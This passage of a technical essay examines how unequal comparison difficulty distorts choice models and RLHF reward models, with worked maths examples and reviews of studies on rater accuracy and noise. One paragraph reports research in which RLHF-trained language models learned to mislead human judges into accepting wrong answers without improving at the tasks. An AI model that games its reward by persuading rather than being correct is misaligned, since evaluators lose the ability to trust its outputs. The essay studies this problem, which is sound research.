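The perfect fit for the snacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each person answered every question once, and anyone whose answers to three questions form a ranking contributes a 1 or a 2 to the sum around the circle. The sum can exceed 2 only if many people give circular answers. In the maths example, raters with identical values who struggle with proofs produce a sum of 1.85, so their answers would also fit a population with different tastes and no differences in difficulty. A good fit therefore shows only that different tastes could explain the answers.

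### Allowing for chance

The percentages in the table don't account for sampling error in the observed frequencies. With 31 answers per pair, the standard error of a frequency can be as large as nine percentage points, so some sets will break a model's conditions by chance. Si's statistical test measures how far the observed point lies outside the convex hull and checks whether sampling error could explain the distance.

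Statisticians often answer such questions with a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw new samples from their data and see how much the result varies. The ordinary bootstrap fails here because the hull has flat faces, edges and corners. Small sampling errors leave the distance at zero if the true point is well inside the hull, but if it is on a face, about half of all samples land outside. The bootstrap treats the observed point as the true one, but the observed point is usually slightly off the face even when the true point is exactly on it. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because the gap between the two points shrinks only as fast as the sampling error.

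Si instead uses a method by Han Hong and Jessie Li, which enlarges the resampled errors until the gap is negligible by comparison, then scales the result back down. In her simulations, the test wrongly rejected populations on the edge of the hull about 5% of the time, as intended. With 100 people who each answered ten questions independently, it correctly rejected populations 76% of the time when each of the three frequencies was 4 percentage points beyond the edge.

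For the images, she used half the answers to find sets that broke the condition for different tastes and the other half to test those sets. The test rejected one of the 22,400 sets of three and 66 of the 174,720 sets of five.

### Asking the same person again

Asking the same rater the same question twice can distinguish differences in taste from momentary errors. Suppose raters compare A with C twice and the second answer doesn't depend on the first. If they all share the same values and find the comparison hard, 47% of them will change their answer (2 × 0.62 × 0.38), whereas none will if they have fixed rankings and never err.

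Two different raters disagree 47% of the time under either explanation, so we can't use statistics on agreement between raters to distinguish the explanations.

Repeated questions also show how much each explanation contributes when both are partly true. Let p be a rater's own probability of choosing C over A, which varies between raters and averages ρ. If R is the share of raters who change their answer, then

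variance of p between raters = ρ(1 − ρ) − R/2.

With ρ at 62%, the first term is 0.236. If 20% of raters changed their answer, the variance of p would be 0.136. Lasting differences between raters would then account for 58% of the variation in answers, and inconsistency within individual raters would account for the rest.

A preference dataset with one label per pair contains no repeated answers, so R is unknown. With labels from a thousand more raters, we could estimate ρ very precisely, but we still couldn't tell how p varies around it. The image data have the same problem, even with 40 answers per question, because the public version doesn't identify who gave each answer.

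If the dataset identifies the raters and each rater compares all three pairs, the analyst can look for signs of difficulty without repeating any questions, by checking whether individual raters answer in a circle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Raters with fixed rankings never do this, but raters who share the original values and difficulties, and err independently on each pair, would do it about 23% of the time.

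In one task of his experiment, Clithero asked the same 31 people ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. 26 of them never changed their answer about either Fruit Snacks or M&M's. Nine of these preferred only the Fruit Snacks to the bar, six only the M&M's, seven both and four neither. Someone with a 60% chance of saying yes each time would give ten identical answers less than 1% of the time. A formal test over all the snacks also rejected the hypothesis that everyone had the same preferences.

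This is better evidence that tastes differ than the fit to the pooled data is. It also suggests that most of these people had no trouble comparing fruit with chocolate, but it doesn't show that all the other pairs were equally easy to compare.

Repeating a question helps separate a person's stable answers from those that fluctuate. The main weakness of this method is that people can repeat their mistakes. They may remember their first answer and stick to it, which a longer gap between the questions would make less likely. But a rater who can't follow the proof may choose A over C every time, however long the gap, and her answers will look exactly like those of someone who prefers A.

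Data on the same people also help in other experiments. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines studies that compare how often people choose a safe option with how often their stated valuations favour it. Even with stable preferences and the paper's strongest assumptions about heterogeneity and noise, half of all possible combinations of the two frequencies could occur. Researchers who have both choices and valuations from each person can make predictions for individuals.

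### People who differ in how noisy they are

Even a long series of answers from each rater can't show whether one rater cares more than another or is less noisy. Suppose two raters' choices follow logistic models. The first rater's coefficients are 1 for layout and 4 for a correct proof, and the second's are 2 and 8. Both raters value a correct proof four times as much as layout. But choices determine only the ratio of value to noise, as with a single pair, so the second rater may care twice as much about everything or be half as noisy.

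Researchers who model consumer and travel choices call differences in noise between people *scale heterogeneity*, and several have tried to measure it separately from differences in taste. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these attempts are misguided. They write each person's coefficients as

θ = αβ,

where β contains her tastes and α, the scale, is larger the less noisy she is. Choices identify only the distribution of the product θ across people. If α and β both follow lognormal distributions, for example, so does their product, and we can shift variation from one to the other without changing any prediction.

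Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* why differences in taste are easy to mistake for differences in noise. Differences in noise make all of a person's coefficients large or small together, which creates a correlation between coefficients. But tastes can be correlated as well. Suppose some people respond strongly to both rebates on efficient appliances and cheap loans, while others dislike borrowing and want rebates instead. A correlation of 0.3 between the two coefficients would combine both of these patterns with any differences in noise, and a researcher couldn't tell how much each contributes.

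The generalized multinomial logit, a popular model, has a parameter for scale, but this doesn't solve the problem. In most applications, this parameter is also the only one that allows coefficients to be correlated, whereas allowing every possible correlation among five attributes would take ten. It therefore absorbs correlations from any source, and can be statistically significant even if everyone is equally noisy. A better fit doesn't show that some people are noisier than others either, since Hess and Rose attribute it to the model's more flexible distributions.

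They think a researcher could make progress by modeling the choices together with other data that depend on α, such as answers to additional survey questions. Their criticism doesn't apply to studies that link noise to something measurable about the person or the choice, but those studies can still mistake differences in taste for differences in noise.

If some raters are noisier than others, pooling their choices can make some pairs look harder to compare than others. Suppose three options are worth 0, 1 and 2 to everyone, and all pairs are equally hard to compare. Half the raters are careful, with a rationality parameter of 4, and half answer at random. In the pooled data, raters choose the middle option over the worst 74.1% of the time and the best over the worst 75.0% of the time. An analyst who knew the values but assumed all raters were equally noisy would conclude that the best and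 worst options were almost twice as hard to compare as the middle and worst.

These raters' pooled choices still satisfy strong transitivity. Each person's choices satisfy it if nobody finds some pairs harder than others, and averaging preserves it if everyone ranks the options the same way. So when pooled choices violate strong transitivity by more than chance allows, differences in noise between people can't be the only cause. Either some pairs are harder than others, or people rank the options differently.

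## What a reward model learns when it treats every comparison as equally hard

Developers usually fit reward models to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. In the maths example, comparing A with B has a difficulty of 0.5, while comparing either with C has a difficulty of 8. To see the error this assumption causes in the fitted model, suppose again that all raters value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 4.

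Let R(x) be the reward, or score, that the model gives answer x. Bradley–Terry predicts that raters choose x over y with frequency F(R(x) − R(y)), where F is the logistic function. The developer looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If the data contain n(x,y) comparisons of x with y, she maximises the sum over all pairs of

n(x,y) × [ρ(x,y) ln F(R(x) − R(y)) + ρ(y,x) ln F(R(y) − R(x))].

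Raising R(x) changes this term at the rate n(x,y) × [ρ(x,y) − F(R(x) − R(y))]. At the maximum, these rates add up to zero for each answer, so each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins.

### Data on two pairs

Suppose the data contain comparisons of A with B and of A with C, but none of B with C. The zero point is arbitrary, so let A have a reward of 0. B appears in only one pair, so its predicted wins match its actual wins only if F(R(B)) = 0.88, which gives R(B) = 2. Likewise, F(R(C)) = 0.62, so R(C) = 0.5. The model reproduces both frequencies exactly, and the developer cannot tell from the data that it ranks a well laid out wrong proof above a right one.

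Each reward is a value difference divided by a difficulty: 1/0.5 for B and 4/8 for C. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the model correctly scores both B and C above A. But the trade-off between layout and proofs depends on the relative size of the two rewards, which the fit distorts by dividing one value difference by 0.5 and the other by 8.

The model also predicts how raters would choose between B and C, a pair they never saw. Using Luce's rule for multiplying odds, it predicts that they would choose B 82% of the time, but they would actually do so 41% of the time. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) derives how sensitive such a prediction is to the choice frequencies it is based on. By its formula, a change of one percentage point in how often raters choose B over A moves the prediction by about 1.4 points.

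Data for training language models often look like this case. As *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, the items are typically unique pairs of a prompt and a response, so the developer fits a function of their features instead of a separate reward for each. In the example, the function might add 2 for a good layout and 0.5 for a correct proof, and apply these weights to answers no rater has seen. *ResponseRank* also notes that rewards are comparable only between items or features connected by similar comparisons. A developer who compares code only with code and essays only with essays has no data to support a claim that a particular piece of code is better than a particular essay.

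### Data on all three pairs

A direct comparison of B with C ought to help. Suppose the data contain all three pairs equally often. For one comparison of each pair, the average numbers of wins are:

- A: 0.12 + 0.38 = 0.50
- B: 0.88 + 0.41 = 1.29
- C: 0.62 + 0.59 = 1.22

An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins than one with a lower reward, because it does better against any third answer and also wins their direct comparison more than half the time. Since predicted wins equal actual wins, the fit ranks the answers by their total wins, and B comes first. To find the rewards, keep A at 0 and solve

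F(R(B)) + F(R(B) − R(C)) = 1.29,
F(R(C)) + F(R(C) − R(B)) = 1.22.

With unrounded totals, the solution is R(B) ≈ 1.16 and R(C) ≈ 1.05. The model predicts that raters choose B over A 76% of the time, C over A 74% of the time and C over B 47% of the time. Each prediction is off by 12 percentage points, but the errors cancel in each answer's total. The last prediction also reverses the raters' preference. They choose C over B 59% of the time, and the developer's data includes those choices.

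*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts a classic proof that explains what goes wrong. If the first of three answers beat the second once, the second beat the third once, and the third beat the first once, reversing all three results leaves every answer's total wins unchanged. If the totals contain all the information about the answers' strengths, the data must be equally probable before and after the reversal, and from this one can derive the Bradley–Terry model. The fit therefore ignores how an answer's wins are spread over its opponents. B gets most of its wins from one easy comparison, while C gets its wins almost equally from two hard ones. By ignoring this difference, the fit discards the evidence of unequal difficulty that violations of strong transitivity reveal.

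### The choice of pairs decides the ranking

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this. The Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predicted and true choice frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of rewards reproduces all the true frequencies, the fit finds it. Otherwise, the mix of pairs in the data determines which frequencies the model gets most wrong.

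In the example, C's reward exceeds B's once the data contain more than 1.39 times as many comparisons of B with C as of each of the other two pairs. The raters' values and difficulties stay the same, and only the developer's sampling changes. The table shows the rewards for different selections of pairs, with A's reward set to 0.

| Pairs in the data | Reward of B | Reward of C | C's lead over A, relative to B's |
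|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and A–C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A–B and B–C | 2 | 2.375 | 1.19 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 |
| All three, equally often | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| True values | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Only the two hard pairs together give the right trade-off, because they are equally difficult, and adding the easy comparison makes it wrong. A developer who discards pairs with inconsistent answers as too noisy would keep A–B and lose the comparisons she needs. Even if she kept them, estimating B's reward of 0.125 with a standard error of 10% would take about 54,000 judgments of each hard pair.

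A perfect fit doesn't prove that the rewards measure value, as the case with two pairs shows. Pukdee and colleagues describe another case, in which developers synthesise comparisons, as they sometimes do, by drawing the winner from a "good" source of answers and the loser, independently, from a "bad" one. Bradley–Terry always fits such data. The reward of an answer is the logarithm of how many times more often the good source produces it than the bad one does, regardless of what any rater would think of it.

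### When the mistake does harm

If every comparison has the same difficulty, the learned rewards are the true values all divided by the same number, so no decision changes. Assuming equal difficulty is also harmless if the model reproduces the observed frequencies and the developer only wants to know which answer is better within each observed pair. For example, a model with weights of 2 and 0.5 will still pick the right proof from two plainly written answers, because the weight on proofs is positive.

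Treating every comparison as equally hard does harm when the developer has to weigh something raters judge easily against something they find hard to judge. The developer from the earlier sections can improve the layout of 100 answers or correct the proofs in 50. The layouts are worth 200 and the proofs 25 according to the rewards from two pairs, and 116 and 53 according to the rewards from three pairs. Their true values are 100 for the layouts and 200 for the proofs.

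Optimising against the reward turns this into a systematic loss. If a system drafts A, B and C for every question and shows the draft with the highest reward, it will always show B. B is worth 1 to the raters, while a draft picked at random would be worth 1.67 on average. Training the system to produce answers with high rewards also pushes it towards good layouts rather than correct proofs.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning against a reward model based on people's votes, and gave people 3 to 10 minutes per task to judge whether the output was correct. The training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% in question answering and 18.3% in programming. The cause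 may differ from that in the maths example, because raters may also have been biased towards persuasive wrong answers. But the calculation above shows that a reward can favour appearance over correctness even when no rater is biased.

Noise alone does not produce this effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. The results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, only slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts the same trend under noise but requires more comparisons. This kind of noise averages out, but differences in difficulty between pairs shift the rewards however much data the developer collects.

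*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in random pairs of a widely used dataset. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap in one model, and swapping 33% halved it in another. The share of pairs that the models ranked correctly did not fall proportionately, so label noise affects the size of rewards more than their order. With half the labels swapped, which left only noise, the correlation between reward and answer length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels. If hard comparisons supply little signal about proofs, a real reward model may rely on superficial features like length instead.

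### How well people judge language models' answers

The best evidence that difficulty varies comes from tasks where researchers know which answer is better. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked 18 software developers to choose between pairs of programs in which one was verifiably correct, faster or more secure. Three developers judged each pair, spending a combined 23.4 minutes on it, and left between 15.1% and 40.3% of the tasks unsolved. Their confidence was "very high" in 31.8% of judgments about correctness, 19.2% about security and 11.3% about efficiency. Judging correctness took 6.8 minutes on average, while judging security or efficiency took about 9. The developers said they could test whether a program works, but needed special knowledge to assess its speed or security.

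In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the output known to be better more often than chance would predict, but only 66.9% of the time. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Users picked a winner in 72.5% of all votes, and in 79% of those where the prompt was just a greeting, even though the answers to a greeting often hardly differed. So a user who picks a winner doesn't necessarily have a strong preference.

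Raters may find code easier to compare when they can run it. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experts who ran the programs agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. No group judged the same programs by reading them, so we can't tell how much running the code contributed to this agreement.

Most of these figures mix difficulty with closeness, and some also reflect disagreement about what makes an answer good. Asking the same people again removes the disagreement between people but leaves difficulty and closeness mixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the field does not yet have tools to tell whether a given label expresses a stable preference, a weak one or none at all.

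*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) attempts to isolate difficulty by first estimating the quality of summaries and then measuring how hard they remain to judge. People and language models agreed moderately about quality (a correlation of 0.37) but less about which summaries were hard to judge (0.28). The correlation for difficulty fell to 0.22 when the researchers removed raters whose scores fitted the statistical model badly. People had more trouble judging coherence, while language models had more trouble judging consistency. Replacing human raters with a language model may therefore change the distortions in a reward model without reducing them.

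She also cannot simply use disagreement as a measure of difficulty. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019), a study of medical text, reports a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 between workers' agreement with each other and a difficulty score based on how well a predictive model agreed with those workers.

### Reward models with variable noise

Researchers know that the noise in preference data is uneven. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement, and calls learning from such data an open challenge. Several models now let the noise vary, and what they can correct depends on what the noise varies with.

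*am-ELO* (2025) gives each annotator a separate noise level, *Labels have Human Values* (2026) gives one to each group of people with shared values, and *MallowsPO* (2024) gives one to each prompt. None of these would help in the maths example, where the same raters judge three answers to the same prompt, because all three pairs would still have the same noise level.

Other methods work with individual pairs but tend to treat closeness as difficulty. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) calls a pair difficult if the two answers have similar scores. If the scores were the raters' true values, A and B would be the most difficult pair in the example, and A and C the easiest. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) learns a scaling factor for each pair, which is large where the preference is strong and small where it is ambiguous, for instance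 because the two responses are very similar. The model then learns a larger reward difference for pairs with a strong preference than for ambiguous ones. With the maths answers, this would probably make the error worse by exaggerating B's lead over A and shrinking C's.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead assumes that raters follow Bradley–Terry and that something then flips some of their labels, with a probability e that depends on the content of the pair. The frequency of C over A becomes

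(1 − e) × F(R(C)) + e × [1 − F(R(C))].

A reward of 0.5 with no flips, a reward of 2 with 34% flips, and a reward of 8 with 38% flips all give 62%. If B has a reward of 2, the reward of 8 gives the true trade-off, but the choices fit all three equally well. A neural network that estimates e from the text can only distinguish them through its assumptions about which texts cause flips.

A more informative restriction is to attach the noise to each answer. In Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, every response has a mean reward and a standard deviation s, and the noise in different responses is independent. The difficulty of a pair is then

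c(x,y) = √(s(x)² + s(y)²).

They prove that comparisons leave the zero point and the unit of these numbers open, but neither affects the trade-off between layout and proofs.

In the maths example, this model nearly determines the trade-off. The squared difficulties of A–C and B–C differ by s(A)² − s(B)², which can't be larger than s(A)² + s(B)², the squared difficulty of A–B. If C is worth v, the difficulties are again 0.5, 2v and 8(v − 1)/3, as in the calculation with the triangle inequality, so

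|4v² − 64(v − 1)²/9| ≤ 0.25.

This puts v between 3.98 and 4.02, whereas the triangle inequality allowed anything from 3.25 to 4.75. With the normal link function that Fang and colleagues use, the range is about 4.00 to 4.05.

The improvement comes entirely from assuming independent noise, which is doubtful here. Let D be C with a good layout. Raters can see at a glance that D is better than C, so the difficulty of this pair should be 0.5. But to explain why A and B are easy to compare with each other and hard to compare with C, the model has to give C a standard deviation of about 8. It has to give D the same, which makes the difficulty of C–D about 11. C and D contain the same proof, so a rater's shared mistakes about it would cancel, but the model leaves this out.

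Fang and colleagues fix the zero point and the unit with two extra labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose a response clears a bar of 0 on 84% of occasions and a bar of 2 on 50%. Under a normal distribution, its mean is one standard deviation above the first bar and exactly at the second, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 2. The labels therefore determine each response's mean and spread without any comparisons. In practice, they derived the labels from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. Their method predicted preferences better than competing methods on four datasets. However, if the scores are too low for correct proofs, the labels will be too.

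### When harder decisions reveal more

Uncertainty can also make preferences easier to infer. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of k, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − k. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is k(1 − q) from treating and (1 − k)q from not treating, so the doctor should treat exactly when q is at least k.

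An observer can therefore infer the trade-off from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of obvious cases can identify k, because when q is 0 or 1 every doctor decides the same way whatever k is. When q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, an estimate within 0.05 of k from 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the bound requires ten times as many decisions.

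This works because the observer knows q for every case and the doctor makes the best decision given q. The doctor is uncertain about the patient, but the decision itself has no noise of unknown size, whereas comparison difficulty adds such noise. To learn the raters' trade-off this way, the analyst would have to offer them a choice between B and a plainly written answer whose proof is right with a stated probability q. The plain answer would be worth 4q on average and B is worth 1, so a rater who decides optimally would switch at q = 25%, and the analyst could conclude that a correct proof is worth four times as much as a good layout.

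Laidlaw and Russell relax the assumption of optimal decisions by letting the doctor ignore some of the evidence, such as certain test results, as long as she makes the best use of the rest. The same number of decisions suffices if the observer knows what she ignores. Otherwise, he needs more data and a further technical condition. But if he assumes only that her average loss is close to the lowest possible, even unlimited decisions do not identify k.

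## Models that compute difficulty from the options' features

Anyone who reads the three maths answers can see that the comparisons with C are hard because they require checking a proof. An analyst can model this by assuming one difficulty for every comparison between a right proof and a wrong one, and another for every comparison where only layout matters. The three choice frequencies then give the true trade-off between layout and proofs, as in the earlier discussion of simple explanations.

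She can't check her assumption with three frequencies and three unknowns (the value of C and the two difficulties), but she can if she adds a fourth answer. If D is again C with a good layout, and the values of layout and proof add up, D is worth 5. Her model then implies, without any new unknowns, that raters choose D over C 88% of the time, D over B 62% and D over A 65%. A second analyst might assume instead that difficulty depends on whether the two layouts differ. His model fits the first three frequencies equally well, with C worth only 1.19, but it implies that raters choose D over A 99% of the time. Judgments of D against A would show which analyst is wrong.

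Features help only if the model limits how they can affect difficulty. Suppose the analyst allows four separate difficulties: one for pairs that differ only in layout, one for pairs that differ only in the proof, one for A–D, where one answer is better on both features, and one for B–C, where each answer is better on one feature. Any value of C above 1 then fits all six frequencies.

### Difficulty from trade-offs

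In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) get their restriction from a theory of what makes comparisons hard. They argue that people struggle to add up advantages and disadvantages across features, so a comparison is easy when the options are similar on each feature or when one is better in every respect.

In their model, a person comparing x with y doesn't know the two values. She receives a noisy signal of which option is better:

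s = sign[u(x) − u(y)] + ε / √τ(x,y).

The sign is +1 if x is better and −1 if y is better, and ε is standard normal noise. The number τ(x,y) is the ease of comparison. Before she sees the signal, she thinks each option is equally likely to be better, so she picks x when s is positive. If x is better, she picks it with probability Φ(√τ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The signal carries no information about how much better x is. The size of the value difference affects her choice only through τ, which rises with what Shubatt and Yang call the value-dissimilarity ratio:

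|u(x) − u(y)| / d(x,y).

Here d(x,y) is a distance that measures how dissimilar the options are. The choice frequency increases with [u(x) − u(y)] / d(x,y). This is the general ratio formula with a comparison difficulty that the analyst can calculate.

For options with several attributes, value is a weighted sum, u(x) = Σ βₖxₖ, and the distance adds up the weighted differences without regard to their direction:

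d(x,y) = Σ |βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|.

Mathematicians call this the L1 distance. If P is the total of x's advantages over y and N the total of its disadvantages, the ratio is (P − N) / (P + N). It equals 1 when x has no disadvantages and 0 when the two totals are equal.

Shubatt and Yang give an example with three attributes, each with a weight of 1.

| Comparison | Difference on each attribute | Value difference | Distance | Ratio |
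|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,7,9) against (3,15,5) | +7, −8, +4 | 3 | 19 | 0.16 |
| (3,14,9) against (3,15,5) | 0, −1, +4 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

The first option in each row is worth 26 and the second 23. The second row comes from the first by moving 7 units from the first attribute to the second, which removes one difference and shrinks another. The two-parameter link function that Shubatt and Yang fitted to choices between phone plans predicts that people would pick the better option 64% of the time in the first row and 86% in the second.

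To measure the distance between two lotteries, the lottery version lines up their outcomes from worst to best and adds up the differences in utility, weighted by probability. One of the paper's lotteries, y, pays $20 with a probability of 20% and $3.20 otherwise. Another lottery, x, pays $27 with a probability of 25% and $3 otherwise. For someone indifferent to risk, x and a sure $9 are both worth $2.44 more than y. But x's payments are more like y's, so the ratio is 0.89 for x and 0.36 for the sure $9. For delayed payments, the distance compares the total each option has paid by each date, with later dates discounted.

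### What the theorem identifies

Five axioms about choice frequencies describe the multi-attribute model:

- Continuity: a small change in an option changes the frequencies only slightly.
- Linearity: only the differences between the two options matter, and multiplying all of them by the same factor changes nothing.
- Moderate transitivity, which any difficulty that behaves like a distance implies.
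- Dominance: if x is at least as good as y on every attribute and better on at least one, people choose x over y at the highest rate found in any pair. Pairs with a trade-off have lower rates.
- Simplification: if x changes so that it matches y on one attribute, and a change on one other attribute keeps its value the same, people who usually chose x over y choose it at least as often as before.

By Theorem 1, when there are more than two attributes and all of them matter to the chooser, the L1 model can generate the frequencies if and only if they satisfy these axioms. The frequencies then determine the link function completely and the attribute weights up to a common factor. With two attributes, the result also requires a sixth axiom, that swapping the attributes makes no difference after adjusting for their weights.

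The analyst can infer the weights from even splits, as with the value of the commuter's time in Manski's method. The analyst can then calculate the ratio for any pair and determine the link function from the observed frequencies.

Weights found from even splits don't depend on the L1 distance. The distance matters more when the analyst has no even splits and must infer the weights from lopsided choices. The theorem assumes that she knows the choice frequency for every possible pair and that attributes vary continuously. Some attributes don't vary continuously. For example, a proof is either right or wrong, so she can't adjust its correctness by degrees until raters are evenly divided.

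Linearity is a strong assumption because it implies that people choose an option that is £2 better on one attribute and £1 worse on another as often as one that is £200 better on the first and £100 worse on the second.

### Phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments

Shubatt and Yang tested the model on three large sets of choices. In two new experiments, participants made 50 choices each between phone plans with two to four kinds of cost, or between streams of payments over the next two years. They saw ten of the questions again. The experiments covered 662 phone-plan problems and 1,097 payment problems, with about 37 choices per problem. For lotteries, they used existing data on nearly 10,000 problems and over a million choices.

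Participants chose phone plans for a hypothetical customer with known usage, so the cheaper plan was the right answer. They made mistakes about 5% of the time when one plan was nearly cheaper on every count. Error rates and inconsistency were more than four times as high at the lowest ratios as at the highest. On the fitted line, people changed their answer to a repeated question 26% of the time at a ratio of 0 and 7% at a ratio of 1.

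These relationships remained when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the value difference. This control tells us little in the phone-plan data, because the value difference came in only two sizes. For the same reason, the data provide little evidence on whether choices stay the same when all the differences between the options are scaled up.

They combined a neural network with the fitted models to measure how much of the variation in choice frequencies can be predicted from the options' features. For phone plans, their model captured 70% of this predictable variation with a three-parameter link function and 62% with a two-parameter one, compared with 56% for the best competing behavioural model. Their model captured 99% for delayed payments and 90% for lotteries, where the best competing models captured 82% and 71%.

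The evidence on mistakes is weaker for lotteries and delayed payments, where nobody knows the right answer. Shubatt and Yang counted a choice as an error if it went against preferences they had estimated with a standard model. That model assumes every choice is equally noisy, which is the assumption in doubt.

Their estimates from lottery choices depend heavily on how they model noise. If the noise is the same in every choice, they estimate the utility of an amount w as w^0.85. If it depends on the distance between the lotteries, they estimate w^0.60. A 50% chance of $20 is worth a sure $8.85 under the first estimate and $6.30 under the second. The second model fits much better, which is a reason to prefer its estimate, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the distance measure captures difficulty.

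### Features that are hard to judge

The L1 model fails on the maths answers. C has the same layout as A and a better proof, so it is at least as good on both attributes, and the model predicts that raters will choose it over A as reliably as they choose B over A. In fact, they choose C over A 62% of the time and B over A 88% of the time. In the model, trade-offs between attributes make a comparison hard, but these raters have trouble judging one of the attributes.

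He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, use a more flexible distance. With two attributes, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between the options. The squared difficulty is

c² = a²Δ₁² + b²Δ₂² + 2qΔ₁Δ₂,

where a and b measure how much each attribute contributes and q allows the contributions to reinforce or offset each other. The term q must be smaller in size than ab, so that the difficulty is always positive. In the maths example, a is the difficulty of comparing layouts and b that of comparing proofs.

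With a logistic link function, the three original frequencies put the value of C between 3.25 and 4.75, the same range that the triangle inequality gave. Adding the fourth answer narrows this range to a single value of about 4.1. The model's formula implies that the squared difficulties of A–D and B–C add up to 2(a² + b²), and only this value meets both that condition and the triangle inequality. The true value is 4, and the estimate is slightly off because the example's difficulties don't follow the formula exactly.

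If the link function is unknown, the analyst can add any positive multiple of the squared value difference to the squared difficulty of every pair. This turns each ratio r into r / √(1 + kr²), where k is the multiple. The order of the ratios stays the same, so a different link function reproduces all the frequencies. With k = 1, comparing A with C would be 8 times as hard as comparing A with B, instead of the actual 16. He and Natenzon prove that sufficiently rich data still identify the attribute weights up to scale. To compare total difficulty between pairs, the analyst needs what they call a special regressor, such as a price that affects value but not difficulty.

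Shubatt and Yang object that this distance can make a choice with trade-offs look easier than one where an option is better outright. Suppose three attributes have equal weights and each contributes equally and separately to the difficulty. Against (0,0,0), the options (4,0,0) and (−1,2,3) both lead by 4. The first has no disadvantages, but its distance is 4 and the second's is 3.74, so under the model people should choose the second more reliably. Improving an option can also make people less likely to choose it under the model, since going from (5,5,0) to (10,5,0) lowers the ratio of lead to distance from 1.41 to 1.34.

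The two models therefore suit different problems, as Shubatt and Yang acknowledge. Their model applies when people can easily rank the options on each attribute, as with the costs of a phone plan. He and Natenzon's model can also apply when a single attribute is hard to judge.

### Noise in single options

An analyst without measured features can assign noise to each option instead of each pair. Thurstone's model does this, and defines a pair's difficulty as the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions of its two options. The table gives the number of unknowns for n options once the zero point and the unit are fixed.

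| Assumption about the noise | Unknowns | 3 options, 3 pairs | 4 options, 6 pairs | 10 options, 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated in any way between options | n − 2 more than the number of pairs | 4 | 8 | 53 |
| Independent, with its own size for each option | 2n − 2 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Independent, with the same size for every option | n − 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

With unrestricted correlations, every pair still has its own difficulty, so adding options widens the gap between the number of unknowns and the number of pairs. With independent noise, four or more options give enough pairs. Fang and colleagues proved that this kind of model is identified up to the zero point and the unit, which having enough pairs doesn't guarantee by itself.

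Four answers are also enough to reject independent noise in the maths example. A–B and C–D together contain each answer's noise once, and so do A–C and B–D, so independent noise requires the squared difficulties to have the same total in both cases. Raters choose the better answer 88% of the time in A–B and C–D, but only 62% of the time in A–C and B–D. Yet whatever the exact values, the difference in value is larger in A–C than in A–B, and larger in B–D than in C–D. Since raters are less accurate despite these larger differences, the total for A–C and B–D must be larger, which rules out independent noise under any link function that is the same for every pair.

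Correlated noise avoids this problem because a rater can make the same mistake about the same proof in C and D. But Shubatt and Yang point out that correlation causes another problem in Natenzon's model, where people receive a noisy signal about each option's value. Take x = (2,0), y = (0,1) and z = (0,0). If people never choose z over x or y, the errors about x and z must be perfectly correlated, and so must the errors about y and z. The errors about x and y are then perfectly correlated too, so people would never make a mistake between x and y either, even though that choice involves a trade-off.

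This resembles the objection to the triangle inequality that uses a rusty scooter worse than both the bicycle and the pony. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the child can reject the scooter every time and still hesitate between the other two. The signal indicates only which option is better, so she can be certain that the bicycle and the pony are both better than the scooter without learning how they compare with each other.

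### Changing the difficulty but not the value

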